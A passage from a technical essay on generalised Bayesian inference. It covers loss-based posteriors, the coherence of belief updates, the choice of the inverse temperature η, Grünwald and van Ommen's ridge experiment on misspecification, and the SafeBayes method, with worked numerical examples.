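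They advise keeping the KL divergence when the tails matter or there are few observations. When there are plenty of data and a later decision has a bounded loss, they suggest total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation between the model and the truth is at most ε, decisions based on the model lose at most 2ε in expected utility, with utility scaled from 0 to 1. A small KL divergence guarantees a small total variation, but total variation can also be small when the KL divergence is large, so ordinary Bayes may reject a model that would have led to good decisions.

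Total variation and the Hellinger divergence both require an estimate of the density of the data, which is hard to get with many variables. The density power divergence needs no such estimate, but in high dimensions almost every observation has a low density under the model, and a poor choice of the parameter a can make the analysis ignore most of the data.

### Survival after colon cancer

Bissiri and colleagues applied their method to survival times for 918 cancer patients and genetic measurements at 15,608 markers on one chromosome, to find which markers were associated with survival. The usual tool is the Cox model, in which a patient's risk of dying at time t is h₀(t) · exp(xβ). The baseline risk h₀(t), common to all patients, is unknown and of no interest here, but a standard Bayesian analysis needs a prior for the entire function.

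The statistician David Cox avoided the baseline in 1972 by using only the order of deaths. At each death, the model gives the probability that this patient died and not one of the others still under observation, and the baseline cancels out of it. Bissiri and colleagues use minus the logarithm of these probabilities as the loss:

l(β) = −Σ log( exp(xᵢβ) / Σ exp(xⱼβ) )

The outer sum is over observed deaths, and the inner sum is over the patients still at risk at the time of each death. The formula printed in the journal lacks the minus sign and sums over all patients. Without the minus sign, the update would favour the coefficients that fit worst. The loss comes from probabilities, so they set η = 1.

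Each coefficient had a Gaussian prior with mean zero and variance 0.5, which expresses the belief that genetic effects are modest. The evidence for each marker was measured by the average of exp(−loss) over the prior, divided by the value of exp(−loss) at β = 0. The evidence was strongest around marker 10,000. At the strongest markers, these ratios agreed well with the p-values from a standard test. At weaker ones, the ratios were more spread out, and markers with rare variants showed less evidence because they carry less information.

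Neighbouring markers are highly correlated, so a peak can reflect one effect or several. To tell these cases apart, the researchers put 800 markers from the region into a single model and gave each a 1/800 prior probability of having an effect. The results strongly favoured a single marker near position 10,200 and showed weaker signs of an effect in a couple of other places. Since the true effects are unknown, the example shows that the method is workable and agrees with standard tests, but not that it finds the right markers more often.

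Another example has no likelihood to start from. The researchers grouped 16 southern US states by their Republican vote in presidential elections from 1900 to 1968. They used the sum of squares within groups as the loss and put a prior on the groupings. The posterior favoured three groups of states and three periods, with considerable uncertainty about whether Virginia and North Carolina belong together. Standard clustering algorithms return a single grouping and don't usually measure this uncertainty.

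### Other routes to the same formula

Other researchers reached the exponential formula with different aims, and their arguments support different claims about it.

The economist Arnold Zellner derived Bayes' rule in 1988 as an efficient way to process information. He compared the input information, in the prior and the likelihood, with the output information, in the posterior and the marginal likelihood. For a candidate posterior q, output minus input is KL(q, q*), which is zero only when q is the Bayes posterior q*. This justifies ordinary Bayes when the analyst has a likelihood. Bissiri and colleagues note that their own version needs no probability distribution for the data. They also note that José Bernardo, in the published discussion of Zellner's paper, questioned whether the information in a prior and the information in a likelihood are comparable.

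In 1990 the computer scientist Volodya Vovk studied how to combine the predictions of several experts. His method multiplies each expert's weight by exp(−η × loss) after every round, and the weights need not represent anyone's beliefs. Its guarantee compares the combined forecast with the best expert and holds however the data arise. In the simplest case, log-loss with η = 1, the weighted average forecast has total loss −log Z, where Z is the sum over experts of starting weight times exp(−total loss). Z is at least as large as the best expert's term in that sum. With three experts and equal starting weights, the combined forecast's total loss therefore exceeds the best expert's by at most log 3, or about 1.10, however many rounds there are.

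Tong Zhang, in 2006, considered estimators that draw θ at random from a distribution q that depends on the data. For independent observations from one distribution, he proved an upper bound on a softened version of the expected loss on new data:

average loss of q on the data + KL(q, π)/(ηn)

Minimising this bound over q gives the generalised posterior. The softened loss is −(1/η) log E[exp(−ηl)], which is never larger than the expected loss. For example, if the loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability and η = 1, the softened loss is 0.38 and the expected loss is 0.5. Turning a bound on the softened loss into a bound on the expected loss therefore takes an extra argument. Martin and Syring write this step as an inequality with no constant, in which the expected loss is at most the softened loss, and this cannot hold in general.

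Olivier Catoni's 2007 monograph belongs to a field called PAC-Bayes, short for "probably approximately correct". Its bounds hold with high probability for every q at once. For losses between 0 and 1, a simple version states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected loss of q on new data is at most

average loss on the data + (KL(q, π) + log(1/δ))/(ηn) + η/8

With 1,000 observations, η = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a divergence of 2, the last two terms add up to 0.0625. The generalised posterior again minimises the bound. *Generalization Certificates for Adversarially Robust Bayesian Linear Regression* (2025) uses generalised posteriors to obtain such guarantees for linear regression.

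The prior in these bounds can be any distribution fixed before seeing the data, and a poor one only makes the bound looser. Bissiri and colleagues call PAC-Bayes complementary to their work, but they object that minimising a bound on the error does not justify treating the result as an update of beliefs. The objection is fair, but a coherent update gives no guarantee about prediction.

### When losses do not add up

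Order coherence assumes that the information in two observations is the sum of their losses, which fits independent observations. If the clerk's duplicate rows arrive as a second batch, the coherent rule counts them in full, because none of the five assumptions concerns dependence between observations.

The Cox loss is not additive over patients either. Suppose there are only two patients, and the first dies while the second is still alive. An analyst who updates on one patient at a time gets a loss of zero both times, because each patient is the only one at risk in their own batch, so the posterior equals the prior. Updating on both patients together changes the beliefs about β. Splitting the data by follow-up time works, because each death contributes the same term whichever batch it falls in. The update in the cancer example is therefore coherent over follow-up time but not over patients,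 so two hospitals could not combine their results simply by passing on a posterior.

Jewson and colleagues describe a similar failure with the Hellinger divergence. Its loss includes an estimate of the data's density, and the estimate from the full sample differs from the estimates from each half. The loss would be additive if the true density were known. They accept the failure because, when the model is wrong, the data may well contain information that the model's likelihood leaves out. The density power divergence avoids the problem because its loss is computed separately for each observation.

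### Replacing the KL divergence

The claim that only the KL divergence is admissible also has conditions. In 2012 Bissiri and Walker proved it within a family of distances that average a function of the ratio q(θ)/π(θ) over the prior. The family includes the reversed divergence, KL(π, q), which makes the posterior depend on the order of the observations. For the three hypotheses, minimising expected loss plus KL(π, q) gives probabilities of 0.440, 0.440 and 0.121 when both observations are used in one step. Taking the losses 0, 1, 2 first and then 1, 0, 1 gives 0.441, 0.469 and 0.090, while the opposite order gives 0.505, 0.407 and 0.087.

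McAlinn and Takanashi also single out the KL divergence within this family, but by a different argument. When a problem consists of two unrelated parts with separate priors and losses, they require the posterior for the whole to be the product of the posteriors for the parts. Within the family, only the KL divergence gives a product whatever the losses are. Their proof relies on a weaker property, that the penalty for the whole is the sum of the penalties for the parts, which the reversed divergence also has. The reversed divergence still fails the product requirement, because it multiplies the prior by 1/(loss + constant), and this factor does not split into a product when the loss is a sum of two losses. They add that the requirement is hard to defend when the parts interact, as with rankings, networks, dependent time series or a constraint on the whole solution. The analyst may then have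 good reason to use another penalty. Someone who wants one rule for all problems can reply that the rule must also work for separable problems.

Knoblauch, Jewson and Damoulas (2019), in *Generalized Variational Inference*, deliberately give up this uniqueness. Their Rule of Three defines a posterior by a loss, a divergence from the prior, and a set of allowed distributions. The choice of loss addresses a wrong likelihood, the choice of divergence addresses a poor prior, and restricting the set addresses limited computing power. Log-loss, the KL divergence and the set of all distributions together give ordinary Bayes.

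Variational inference picks the best distribution from a manageable set, such as Gaussians with independent coefficients. Since J(q) = KL(q, q*) − log Z, where q* is the exact posterior, minimising J over the set also minimises the KL divergence from the exact posterior. Knoblauch and colleagues conclude that anyone who accepts J as the criterion should prefer this approximation to one that minimises a different divergence from the exact posterior. If its intervals are too narrow, they recommend changing the divergence from the prior inside J. That changes the question the analyst is asking, and the analyst has to justify it as a change of question.

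They report better predictions from such posteriors in Bayesian neural networks and in deep Gaussian processes, which are layered models for unknown functions. Better predictions are a good reason to use a method, but they do not resolve the objection about coherence. An analyst can avoid inconsistent answers by always starting from the original prior and all the data. The posterior can then no longer serve as the prior for the next batch, so the analyst has to store every observation and repeat the calculation whenever new data arrive.

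Martin and Syring doubt that coherence is enough to justify any of these posteriors, and prefer to judge them by how they behave over repeated samples. They prove that the generalised posterior concentrates around θ* as the data grow if three conditions hold: the average loss converges to the expected loss uniformly over θ, values of θ away from θ* have clearly higher expected loss, and, for every ε > 0, the prior gives positive probability to the values of θ whose expected loss is within ε of its value at θ*. The result holds for any fixed η, which affects the width of the posterior but not the value it concentrates around.

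## What may be claimed for a loss-based posterior

The generalised posterior for the three points under absolute error put 95% of its probability on slopes between 0.19 and 1.40. An analyst who publishes that interval has to explain what the 95% means. It could measure how strongly someone should believe that the interval contains the best slope under absolute error, or it could be a share of weight that a rule spreads over candidate slopes, with no claim about how likely each one is.

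### The case for belief

Bissiri and colleagues defend the first reading. The slope that minimises expected loss exists whether or not any noise model is true, so an analyst can have beliefs about it before seeing data. They argue that there must be some way to update those beliefs when independent data arrive, and that under their assumptions the exponential rule is the only one possible. They call the resulting posterior "a valid coherent representation of subjective uncertainty" about the minimiser, and deny that it approximates some better posterior.

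Jewson and colleagues add that the analyst must then be prepared to offer betting odds based on this posterior. Those odds depend heavily on η. For the three points with σ² = 1 and a prior variance of 1/2, the odds against a negative slope are about 1,700 to 1 at η = 1 and 65 to 1 at η = 1/2. Someone with full beliefs about how the data arise cannot adjust the odds by choosing η, because conditional probability fixes them.

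The weakest part of the argument is its assumption that the update uses only the prior and the loss. People's beliefs about a median after seeing data normally also depend on their beliefs about the shape of the distribution, which the loss leaves out. *Generalized Posteriors in Approximate Bayesian Computation* (2020) accepts the 2016 result but calls its definition of coherent updating restrictive.

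### Belief posteriors and decision posteriors

McAlinn and Takanashi distinguish two things called posteriors. A belief posterior is what someone believes about the parameter after conditioning on the data, which requires a joint probability model of the parameter and the data. Its justification goes back to Leonard Savage, who in 1954 derived probabilities from a person's preferences among actions with uncertain results. A decision posterior is a rule, chosen after seeing the data, that spreads weight over the available options. The rule is penalized for departing from a default starting distribution π, which need not express anyone's beliefs.

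A generalised posterior equals an ordinary Bayesian posterior with the same prior exactly when η times the loss is minus the log of some probability density for the data, apart from a term that does not involve the parameter. To test this, the analyst can take one observation, integrate exp(−η × loss) over all its possible values, and check whether the result depends on the parameter. If it doesn't, dividing exp(−η × loss) by the integral gives a proper likelihood.

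McAlinn and Takanashi state that an ordinary posterior always passes this test, but this overlooks the data-only term that their own theorem allows. For example, expanding (y − θ)²/2 and dropping y²/2 leaves the posterior for θ unchanged but makes the integral infinite. A loss really fails only if no factor that depends on the data alone can make the integral constant. No such factor exists for the failures in this table, where p is the modelled probability of the outcome "yes".

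| Loss for one observation | Integral (or sum) over y | Ordinary Bayes with the same prior? |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian log-loss, σ² known | (2πσ²)^((1−η)/2) / √η | yes, at any η |
| Gaussian log-loss, σ² unknown | the same expression | only at η = 1 |
| Absolute error | 2/η | yes, with Laplace noise |
| Tukey's biweight | infinite | no |
| Logistic log-loss | p^η + (1 − p)^η | only at η = 1 |

If a loss depends only on the residual y − βx, the integral of exp(−η·loss) over y is the same for every slope β, because changing the slope only shifts the curve along the y axis. For squared error, absolute error and Huber loss, this integral is also finite, so each corresponds to a likelihood at any fixed η > 0. Tukey's loss does not, because it is bounded, so exp(−η·loss) never drops below a positive constant and the integral is infinite. Multiplying by a factor that depends only on the data could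 make the integral finite, but its value would then depend on the slope.

When σ² is a parameter, the integral of the tempered Gaussian density over the observation depends on σ². At η = 1/2 it is 2.24 for σ² = 1 and 3.17 for σ² = 4. The tempered posterior is the same as an ordinary Bayesian posterior with noise variance σ²/η and a prior multiplied by (σ²)^((1−η)/2) for every observation. After 20 observations at η = 1/2, the implied prior favours σ² = 4 over σ² = 1 by an extra factor of 1,024. A prior should not depend on how many observations will follow. Lee, Liu and Nicholls (2025) make the same distinction between known and unknown variance in *Bayesian inference for the learning rate in Generalised Bayesian Inference*. They describe tempering with known variance as standard Bayesian inference with a rescaled likelihood, and use the normal–inverse-gamma model as their non-Bayesian example.

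(With a fixed sample size, a suitable power of the residual sum of squares can make the tempered Gaussian likelihood for the whole sample integrate to a constant. But the resulting model treats the observations as dependent, and its version for eleven observations contradicts its version for ten.)

Dividing exp(−η × loss) by its integral in an attempt to repair a failing loss changes the update. For a tempered logistic likelihood, the division produces a logistic model with coefficient ηβ in place of β, so at η = 1/2 the estimate of β converges to twice its original value.

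The answer also depends on which data are possible. In the clerk's file, every row appears twice, so only matching pairs are possible. The square roots of two equal densities multiply to the original density, which integrates to one. Tempering with η = 1/2 therefore gives an ordinary belief posterior for this file, even when σ² is unknown.

Passing the test shows only that someone could hold these beliefs. Absolute error at η = 1 gives the posterior of someone sure that the errors follow a Laplace distribution with scale 1. An analyst who chose absolute error to avoid a noise model presumably doesn't believe that. The Gaussian posterior in the example with error variance x² also passes, but its 95% intervals covered the true slope only 74% of the time.

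Bochkina describes a looser way to read the tempered posterior as belief, due to Grünwald and van Ommen. It multiplies the tempered likelihood by g(y)/f(y | θ*)^η, where g is the true density and θ* the KL-optimal parameter. If the product integrates to at most one over y for every θ, it defines a probability model, with any leftover probability assigned to an event nobody observes. The model is correctly specified because the product equals g at θ*. Its ordinary posterior is the tempered posterior because the added factor does not depend on θ. If the original model assumes a noise variance of 1 and the truth is Gaussian with variance 4, the condition holds for η up to 1/4. Since g and θ* are unknown, Bochkina treats this only as an interpretation.

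### Three meanings of coherence

Both sides call their posteriors coherent, but they mean different things by it. One classical meaning concerns bets. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) defines a Dutch book as a set of bets that the person taking them considers individually fair but that together lose money under every hypothesis. *Conditions for compatibility of quantum state assignments* calls probabilities consistent if they never force their holder to accept bets that lose in every outcome the holder thinks possible. At any single moment, a generalised posterior meets this standard because it follows the rules of probability.

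Trouble can start when the same person also bets before the data arrive. Logistic regression with a single predictor value is equivalent to tossing a coin with an unknown chance of heads. Suppose that chance is 1/4, 1/2 or 3/4, with equal prior probabilities, and the analyst updates on one toss with η = 1/2. The new probabilities are proportional to the square roots of the likelihoods:

| | Chance 1/4 | Chance 1/2 | Chance 3/4 |
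|---|---|---|---|
| Before the toss | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| After heads | 0.241 | 0.341 | 0.418 |
| After tails | 0.418 | 0.341 | 0.241 |

The toss raises the probability that the coin is fair from 1/3 to 0.341, whether it lands heads or tails. Under ordinary Bayes, the probability would stay at 1/3. An opponent can pay the analyst $333.33 for a ticket worth $1,000 if the coin is fair, then sell it back after the toss for $341.08, so the analyst is certain to lose $7.75. This holds whatever the probability of heads, so no joint beliefs about the coin and the toss could have produced these numbers.

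In the coin example, the tempered rule also violates dynamic consistency, the requirement in Savage's tradition that a plan made before the data arrive should still look best afterwards. Before the toss, the analyst would sell the ticket for $337, but would regret the sale whichever way the coin landed. The rule nevertheless satisfies order coherence.

The sure loss applies only to someone who treats both the prior and the posterior as betting prices. An analyst who uses π as a default and never bets on it can ignore the opponent, but can then no longer claim that π expresses beliefs.

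Order coherence can hold even for updates that deliberately ignore evidence. In a cut model, an analyst has reliable data about a parameter φ and suspect data that depend on both φ and another parameter θ. The analyst uses the suspect data to learn about θ but not to update beliefs about φ. The loss for this update depends on current beliefs about θ, so the ordinary additivity assumption fails. Nicholls, Lee and colleagues (2022) prove in *Valid belief updates for prequentially additive loss functions arising in Semi-Modular Inference* that the update is still order-coherent, because the losses add up when each batch's loss uses the beliefs held as that batch arrives. They regard order coherence as an axiom for any belief update. McAlinn and Takanashi treat it as a substitute for dynamic consistency and do not think it supports the same claims.

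### Why a rule would spread its weight

If a loss-based posterior is a decision rule, it needs a reason to spread its weight over many slopes. With half the squared error as the loss, the total loss on the three points is 0.96 for the least-squares slope and averages 1.50 over the posterior at η = 1. A person who only wants a low expected loss should put all the weight on the least-squares slope.

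This is McAlinn and Takanashi's objection to justifying the whole score J by expected-utility theory. It rests on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's independence axiom, under which mixing each of two rules with the same third rule must not reverse someone's preference between them. Randomising can then do no more than choose between equally preferred rules.

Keeping the spread requires preferences that violate independence, and the KL penalty produces such preferences. In the earlier example of three hypotheses with total losses of 1, 1 and 3, choosing either the first or the second hypothesis alone scores 1 + log 3 = 2.10, where lower is better. An even mixture of the two scores 1.41. A person whose preferences satisfy independence and who is indifferent between two options must also be indifferent between either option and a coin toss between them, but a person who minimises the penalised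 loss strictly prefers the toss.

Economists use similar penalties to model people who distrust their own models or find information hard to acquire. If leaving a default is penalized in this way, the posterior's spread is a reasonable response, but that does not make it a measure of uncertainty about the slope. Anyone who wants the interval to contain the best slope 95% of the time has to choose η for that purpose.

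### The normalising constant is not evidence

In ordinary Bayesian inference, the Bayes factor is the ratio of two models' marginal likelihoods, and it measures how strongly the data favour one model over the other. The normalising constant Z of a generalised posterior corresponds to the marginal likelihood, and is the average of exp(−η × loss) over the prior.

Adding to the loss a term c that depends only on the data multiplies the normalizing constant Z by exp(−ηc) and leaves the posterior unchanged. Two programs can therefore produce identical posteriors and very different values of Z.

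The table compares half the squared error with the absolute error on the three points, using η = 1 and the Gaussian prior of variance 1/2 for both. Neither posterior changes from row to row.

| Convention | Z for squared error ÷ Z for absolute error |
|---|---|
| Losses as written | 2.2 |
| Constant 7 (half the sum of y²) dropped from the squared error | about 2,400 |
| Each loss reduced by its minimum | 0.79 |
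| Each loss turned into a proper density | 1.13 |

Subtracting the minimum would settle the convention, but it discards the difference in how well the two best slopes fit. McAlinn and Takanashi point out that what remains measures how tightly each posterior concentrates around its own best slope. Only the last row is a Bayes factor, comparing Gaussian noise with variance 1 to Laplace noise with scale 1. It exists because both losses pass the normalisation test. Tukey's loss fails that test, so a comparison involving it has no such row.

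Bissiri and colleagues use ratios of this kind, which they call general Bayes factors, to judge whether a genetic marker has an effect. Both of their hypotheses use the same loss, so a term that depends only on the data cancels from the ratio, but η does not. For the three points, the ratio favoring a slope with the Gaussian prior over a slope of zero is 70 at η = 1 and 4.9 at η = 1/2. For a loss that, unlike theirs, does not come from probabilities, the strength of the evidence is as arbitrary as the choice of η.

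McAlinn and Takanashi recommend comparing models by their predictions. For each observation, the analyst updates on the earlier ones, predicts the new one with a full distribution, and scores the prediction with a proper scoring rule. Adding a term to the loss that depends only on the data does not change the total score. On its own, a posterior for a median predicts only the median, so the analyst has to supply a family of distributions or score the point predictions, for example by absolute error.

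This generalises the Bayes factor, because minus the log of an ordinary marginal likelihood is a sum of log-losses from sequential predictions. For the three points, the totals are 5.52 for the Gaussian model and 5.63 for the Laplace model, and the difference is the log of the 1.13 in the table. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (2014) suggests replacing log-loss in this sum with other proper scores.

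When η differs from 1, the order of the observations matters. Grünwald and van Ommen note that the generalised predictive distributions for successive observations no longer multiply to the joint one. At η = 1/2, with predictions from the original Gaussian density, the total is 5.638 for the three points in the given order and 5.642 in reverse. The difference is small here, but an analyst should still fix the order in advance or average over several orders.

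*General Bayesian Loss Function Selection and the use of Improper Models* uses the Hyvärinen score for losses that do not correspond to any proper density. The score depends only on derivatives of the log density with respect to y, so an unknown normalising constant drops out, even if it is infinite. Terms in the data alone, such as y²/2, remain, so the analyst has to keep every term that contains y.

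### Changing η between batches

Order coherence fails if an analyst updates on the first of the three points with η = 1/2, then re-estimates η as 1 and updates on the other two. With σ² = 1 and the usual prior, the posterior precision is 2 + 1/2 + 13 = 15.5, and the slope is 12.5/15.5 = 0.806. Updating on all three points at η = 1 gives a slope of 0.8125.

The gap can be much larger. The slope is 0.704 if the first batch contains the first two points and 0.870 if it contains only the third. All these analyses use the same data and the same final η, and differ only in when the observations arrived.

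The remedy is to fix η in advance, or to recompute from the original prior with the new η whenever it changes. For ridge regression with known σ², recomputing needs only XᵀX and Xᵀy, not the individual rows. An analyst who has only an earlier posterior, the prior and the old η can also correct the posterior. The posterior divided by the prior is proportional to exp(−η × loss), so raising this ratio to the power (new η)/(old η) and multiplying by the prior gives the posterior at the new η. The prior precision is 2, and the posterior precision after the first point is 2.5 at η = 1/2. Doubling the increase from 0.5 to 1 gives a precision of 3 at η = 1.

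If the rule for choosing η depends on the order of the data, that order still affects the answer after recomputing. SafeBayes has this dependence because it predicts each observation from earlier ones.

Putting a prior on η and updating it together with θ would also preserve order coherence, but it fails because the data always push η towards zero, since exp(−η × loss) is largest at η = 0 whenever the loss is positive. Bissiri and colleagues offset this by multiplying by η^ξ, where the analyst has to choose a positive ξ. Under absolute error, setting ξ to the number of observations gives an ordinary Laplace model with unknown scale, in which η measures the size of the errors and does not correct for a wrong noise model. Bochkina rejects learning η in this way, as do Lee and colleagues, who put a prior on η but update it with held-out data.

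### What to report

McAlinn and Takanashi give a list of items that an applied analysis should report. Combined with their checklist and the batch problem, it comes to this:

- The loss and its units. Recording y in units ten times smaller multiplies absolute error by ten, so η must fall to a tenth of its value to give the same posterior.
- The value of η, the method and data used to choose it, and whether it changed between batches.
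- What the starting distribution represents, and how much the conclusions change under other reasonable choices.
- Whether the posterior expresses beliefs or is a decision rule, and in the first case, which likelihood it implies.
- Any division of the problem into independent parts, if the argument for the KL penalty relies on one.
- The criterion for comparing models, with the order of the data if the predictions are sequential.
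- Any constants added to the loss or dropped from it.

For the absolute-error analysis of the three points, the entry on η would have to record that the value of 1 was chosen for convenience. The 95% interval from 0.19 to 1.40 describes the beliefs of someone who accepts the Gaussian prior and Laplace errors with scale 1. For anyone else, it contains 95% of the posterior weight under an updating rule whose η nobody has calibrated.

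## Choosing the inverse temperature by prediction

Until someone calibrates η, the width of a generalised posterior is arbitrary. In ridge regression the slopes are arbitrary too, because tempering changes the penalty from λ to λ/η. One remedy is to try several values of η and keep the one that predicts new observations best. The choice can depend heavily on how the analyst scores the predictions. In simulations by Grünwald and van Ommen (2017), squared error and log-loss favoured very different values.

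### A ridge experiment with easy points

Their ridge experiment has 50 predictors, each an independent standard normal variable. Four of them have a coefficient of 0.1, and the other 46 have a coefficient of zero. In the correct-model runs, every observation has Gaussian noise with variance 1/40. In the wrong-model runs, each observation depends on a coin toss. If it lands heads, all the predictors and the response are exactly zero. If it lands tails, the observation follows the same equation as in the correct-model runs, with noise variance 1/20.

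The average noise variance is 1/40 = 0.025 in both settings, so the KL-optimal coefficients and variance are the same, and no method can have an expected squared error below 0.025. The zeros are "easy" points because they lie exactly on the true regression line. The model is wrong only in assuming equal noise variance, and there are no outliers.

Given σ², the prior gives each coefficient a variance of σ². The ridge penalty is therefore 1 under ordinary Bayes and 1/η under tempering. The noise variance has an inverse-gamma prior with a₀ = 1. (The article prints b₀ = 40, but Grünwald and van Ommen, in *Supplementary material of “Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models”*, set it to 1/40, which matches the true noise variance.)

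The experiment compares ordinary Bayes, ordinary Bayes with the penalty chosen by marginal likelihood, and two versions of SafeBayes, a method for choosing η. It measures squared-error risk, which is the expected squared error on a new observation, and overconfidence, which is that risk divided by the squared error the fitted model predicts. A ratio of 1 means the model estimates its own error correctly, and a higher ratio means it underestimates it.

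When the model was wrong, ordinary Bayes had a high risk and was badly overconfident, and it recovered only slowly as the sample grew. Choosing the penalty by marginal likelihood or putting a prior on it failed in the same way. Both versions of SafeBayes did well even in small samples. The in-model version had the lower risk, but its error estimates were too high. The randomised version predicted slightly worse, but its error estimates were more accurate.

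Grünwald and van Ommen present these risks as graphs. The table uses a standard approximation for ridge regression with many independent predictors to show how large the effect is with 100 observations, 50 of which are easy in the wrong-model setting.

| η | Penalty | Risk, wrong model | Risk, correct model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.103 | 0.048 |
| 1/2 | 2 | 0.078 | 0.047 |
| 1/8 | 8 | 0.050 | 0.042 |
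| 1/64 | 64 | 0.038 | 0.039 |

Always predicting zero would give a risk of 0.045 in the wrong-model setting, less than half that of ordinary Bayes. The easy points carry no information about the slopes, which leaves 50 observations to estimate 50 slopes. Least squares could fit those observations exactly, noise included, and a penalty of 1 does little to prevent this.

The marginal likelihood cannot correct this. With an intercept of zero, an easy point has zero residual whatever the slopes are, so its likelihood depends only on σ² and rises as σ² falls. A small σ² fits the other observations only if the slopes fit their noise closely, which requires a weak penalty. In the setting of the table, leaving aside the prior on σ², the marginal likelihood keeps rising as the penalty falls towards zero. In a related polynomial regression, ordinary Bayes predicted well from the noisy half of the data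 alone, but badly once the easy points were added.

In the correct-model runs, Grünwald and van Ommen had expected ordinary Bayes to do best, but both versions of SafeBayes had a lower risk, and marginal-likelihood tuning did best on every measure. This happened because the mean squared coefficient is 0.0008 while the prior variance is about 0.025, so a penalty of 1 is too weak even when the noise model is right. The ratio of noise variance to mean squared coefficient suggests a penalty of about 31. (The article says the prior variance and the true one differ by a factor of 1,000, but with σ² at 1/40 the stated prior makes the factor about 30.) When the true coefficients were drawn from the prior, ordinary Bayes did at least as well as any other method. SafeBayes then usually picked an η of 1/2 or 1/4 and was only slightly worse.

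The authors call their wrong-model setting "evilly chosen". When they gave the easy points a small variance, the same problems appeared on a smaller scale. In experiments that averaged over models of different sizes, ordinary Bayes did well when they fixed σ² far above its best value. It also did well under one standard alternative prior, until the share of easy points rose a little above half. They do not prove that the posterior stays wrong forever, and in the ridge experiment it does recover. But the problem also appears in real data. In a master's thesis, Rianne de Heide found that SafeBayes clearly outperformed ordinary Bayes on daily maximum temperatures in Seattle and on air-pollution data from London.

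### A mixture that predicts better than its parts

None of this showed up in the log-loss, because a mixture of bad models can have a lower log-loss than the best single model. For example, suppose the coin is fair but the coin model allows only 1/4 and 3/4 as the chance of heads. Each value alone has an expected log-loss of 0.837 per toss. A forecaster who gives each value half the weight predicts heads with probability 1/2, which the model does not allow as a chance of heads. This forecaster's expected log-loss is 0.693.

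Something similar happens in regression. The Bayesian prediction averages over the posterior, so its variance is σ² plus a contribution from uncertainty about the slopes. That contribution grows with the size of the predictors and is zero at the easy points, where all predictors are zero. The predictive variance is therefore smaller at the easy points than elsewhere, as it is under the true distribution. No single model in the family can have this property.

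Suppose the predictive variance is 0.005 at the easy points and 0.1 at the others, where the mean squared distance between the predicted mean and the true line is 0.05. The expected log-loss is then −0.73, lower than the KL-optimal model's −0.43, but the squared-error risk is 0.05, twice that of the KL-optimal model. So the link between log-loss and squared error that holds for each Gaussian model does not hold for mixtures of them.

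Andrew Barron proved in 1998 that ordinary Bayesian predictions, scored by log-loss and averaged over the sample, cannot be much worse than those of the best distribution in the model, even if the model is wrong. In the version of the experiment that averages over models with 0 to 50 predictors, the bound on the total expected excess loss grows only like 3 log n. The posterior can meet such a bound by concentrating near the best distribution, or by staying spread over worse distributions whose mixture predicts better than the best one. Grünwald and van Ommen call the second case hypercompression, because in data compression a lower log-loss means a shorter code.

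They demonstrate it on one simulated sample from the model-averaging experiment. Until about 100 observations, ordinary Bayes had a lower total log-loss than the KL-optimal distribution, by more than 30 units near n = 90.

Such a lead is almost impossible if the model is right. The ratio of the Bayesian predictive density of the data to the density under the true parameter has an expected value of at most 1, so by Markov's inequality the chance that it exceeds e^K is at most e^−K. The same bound holds when the true parameter is drawn from the prior. Under the model and prior, the observed lead therefore had a probability below e^−30, or about one in ten trillion. Over the same stretch of data, the average squared-error risk was about three times the best possible.

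### Benign and bad misspecification

A wrong model does not always allow hypercompression. Misspecification is bad if some mixture of the model's distributions is closer to the truth in KL divergence than any single member, and benign otherwise. The two-valued coin model can be misspecified in either way. If the true chance of heads is 0.9, the closest value in the model is 3/4. Every mixture gives a chance between 1/4 and 3/4, so none is closer, and the misspecification is benign. If the true chance is 0.6, a suitable mixture matches it exactly, and the misspecification is bad.

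A model that allowed every chance from 1/4 to 3/4 would not have this problem, because it contains all of its mixtures. Linear regression does not contain all of its mixtures, even though its slopes can take any value. Averaging the Gaussian densities around two different lines gives a density that can have two peaks and whose variance changes with x. A model that contained all such mixtures would be far too large to be practical.

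### Why a smaller η can help

An η below 1 can turn a badly misspecified model into a well-specified one. The reweighted model from the discussion of belief posteriors multiplies the true density g(y) by (f(y | θ)/f(y | θ*))^η, where θ* is the KL-optimal parameter. If this product integrates to at most 1 over y for every θ, the usual concentration results apply to the tempered posterior.

For the two-valued coin with a true chance of 0.6, the KL-optimal value is 3/4 and the condition is

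0.6 · 3^−η + 0.4 · 3^η ≤ 1

which holds for η up to log 1.5 / log 3, or about 0.37. At that η, a toss of heads favours 3/4 over 1/4 by a factor of 1.5 instead of 3. Two coins with chances 0.6 and 0.4 would give the same factor, so tempering has in effect replaced the model by one that contains the truth. With a true chance of 0.9 the limit is η = 2, and ordinary Bayes is already safe.

This model of two coins also passes the normalisation test, since the tempered likelihood has the same sum over outcomes for both coins. Adding a third coin with chance 1/2 makes the test fail at every η except 1, but the reweighted model still exists for η up to about 0.24 if the true chance is 0.6. The normalisation test determines whether someone could hold the posterior as a belief, while the reweighted model only explains why the posterior concentrates.

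It also explains the bets in which every toss raised the probability that the coin was fair. If the coin is fair and η = 1/2, then in the reweighted model the values 1/4 and 3/4 each assign a 3.4% probability to an event that never happens, so any ordinary toss counts slightly against them.

In the ridge experiment with σ² fixed at 1/40, the condition holds for η up to 1/2, because the noise variance away from the easy points is twice the assumed one. When σ² is free, the condition strictly speaking fails for every positive η, because the density at an easy point grows without bound as σ² approaches zero, although Grünwald and van Ommen state that the condition holds up to some positive η in their full setting. At η = 0.1, however, it fails only for values of σ² below about a millionth of the best one.

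A smaller η slows the posterior's concentration to about the rate it would have with ηn observations, so the best η is close to the largest one that satisfies the condition, at least in large samples. At n = 100, the best η in the table is far below 1/2, because η both compensates for the doubled noise variance and strengthens a penalty that was too weak for 46 irrelevant predictors.

### SafeBayes

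Peter Grünwald proposed SafeBayes in 2012. It chooses η by predicting each observation from the ones before it:

1. Choose a grid of values for η that starts at 1 and falls by a constant factor. The ridge experiment halved η each time, down to 2⁻¹⁶.
2. For each η, go through the observations in order. Before each one, compute the tempered posterior from the prior and all the earlier observations.
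3. Score that posterior on the next observation.
4. Add up the scores and keep the η with the lowest total. If there is a tie, keep the largest η.
5. Compute the final posterior from all the data with that η.

The versions differ in how they score:

| Method | Score for the next observation |
|---|---|
| Marginal likelihood | −log E[f(y \| x, θ)] |
| Randomised SafeBayes | E[−log f(y \| x, θ)] |
| In-model SafeBayes | −log f(y \| x, E[θ]) |

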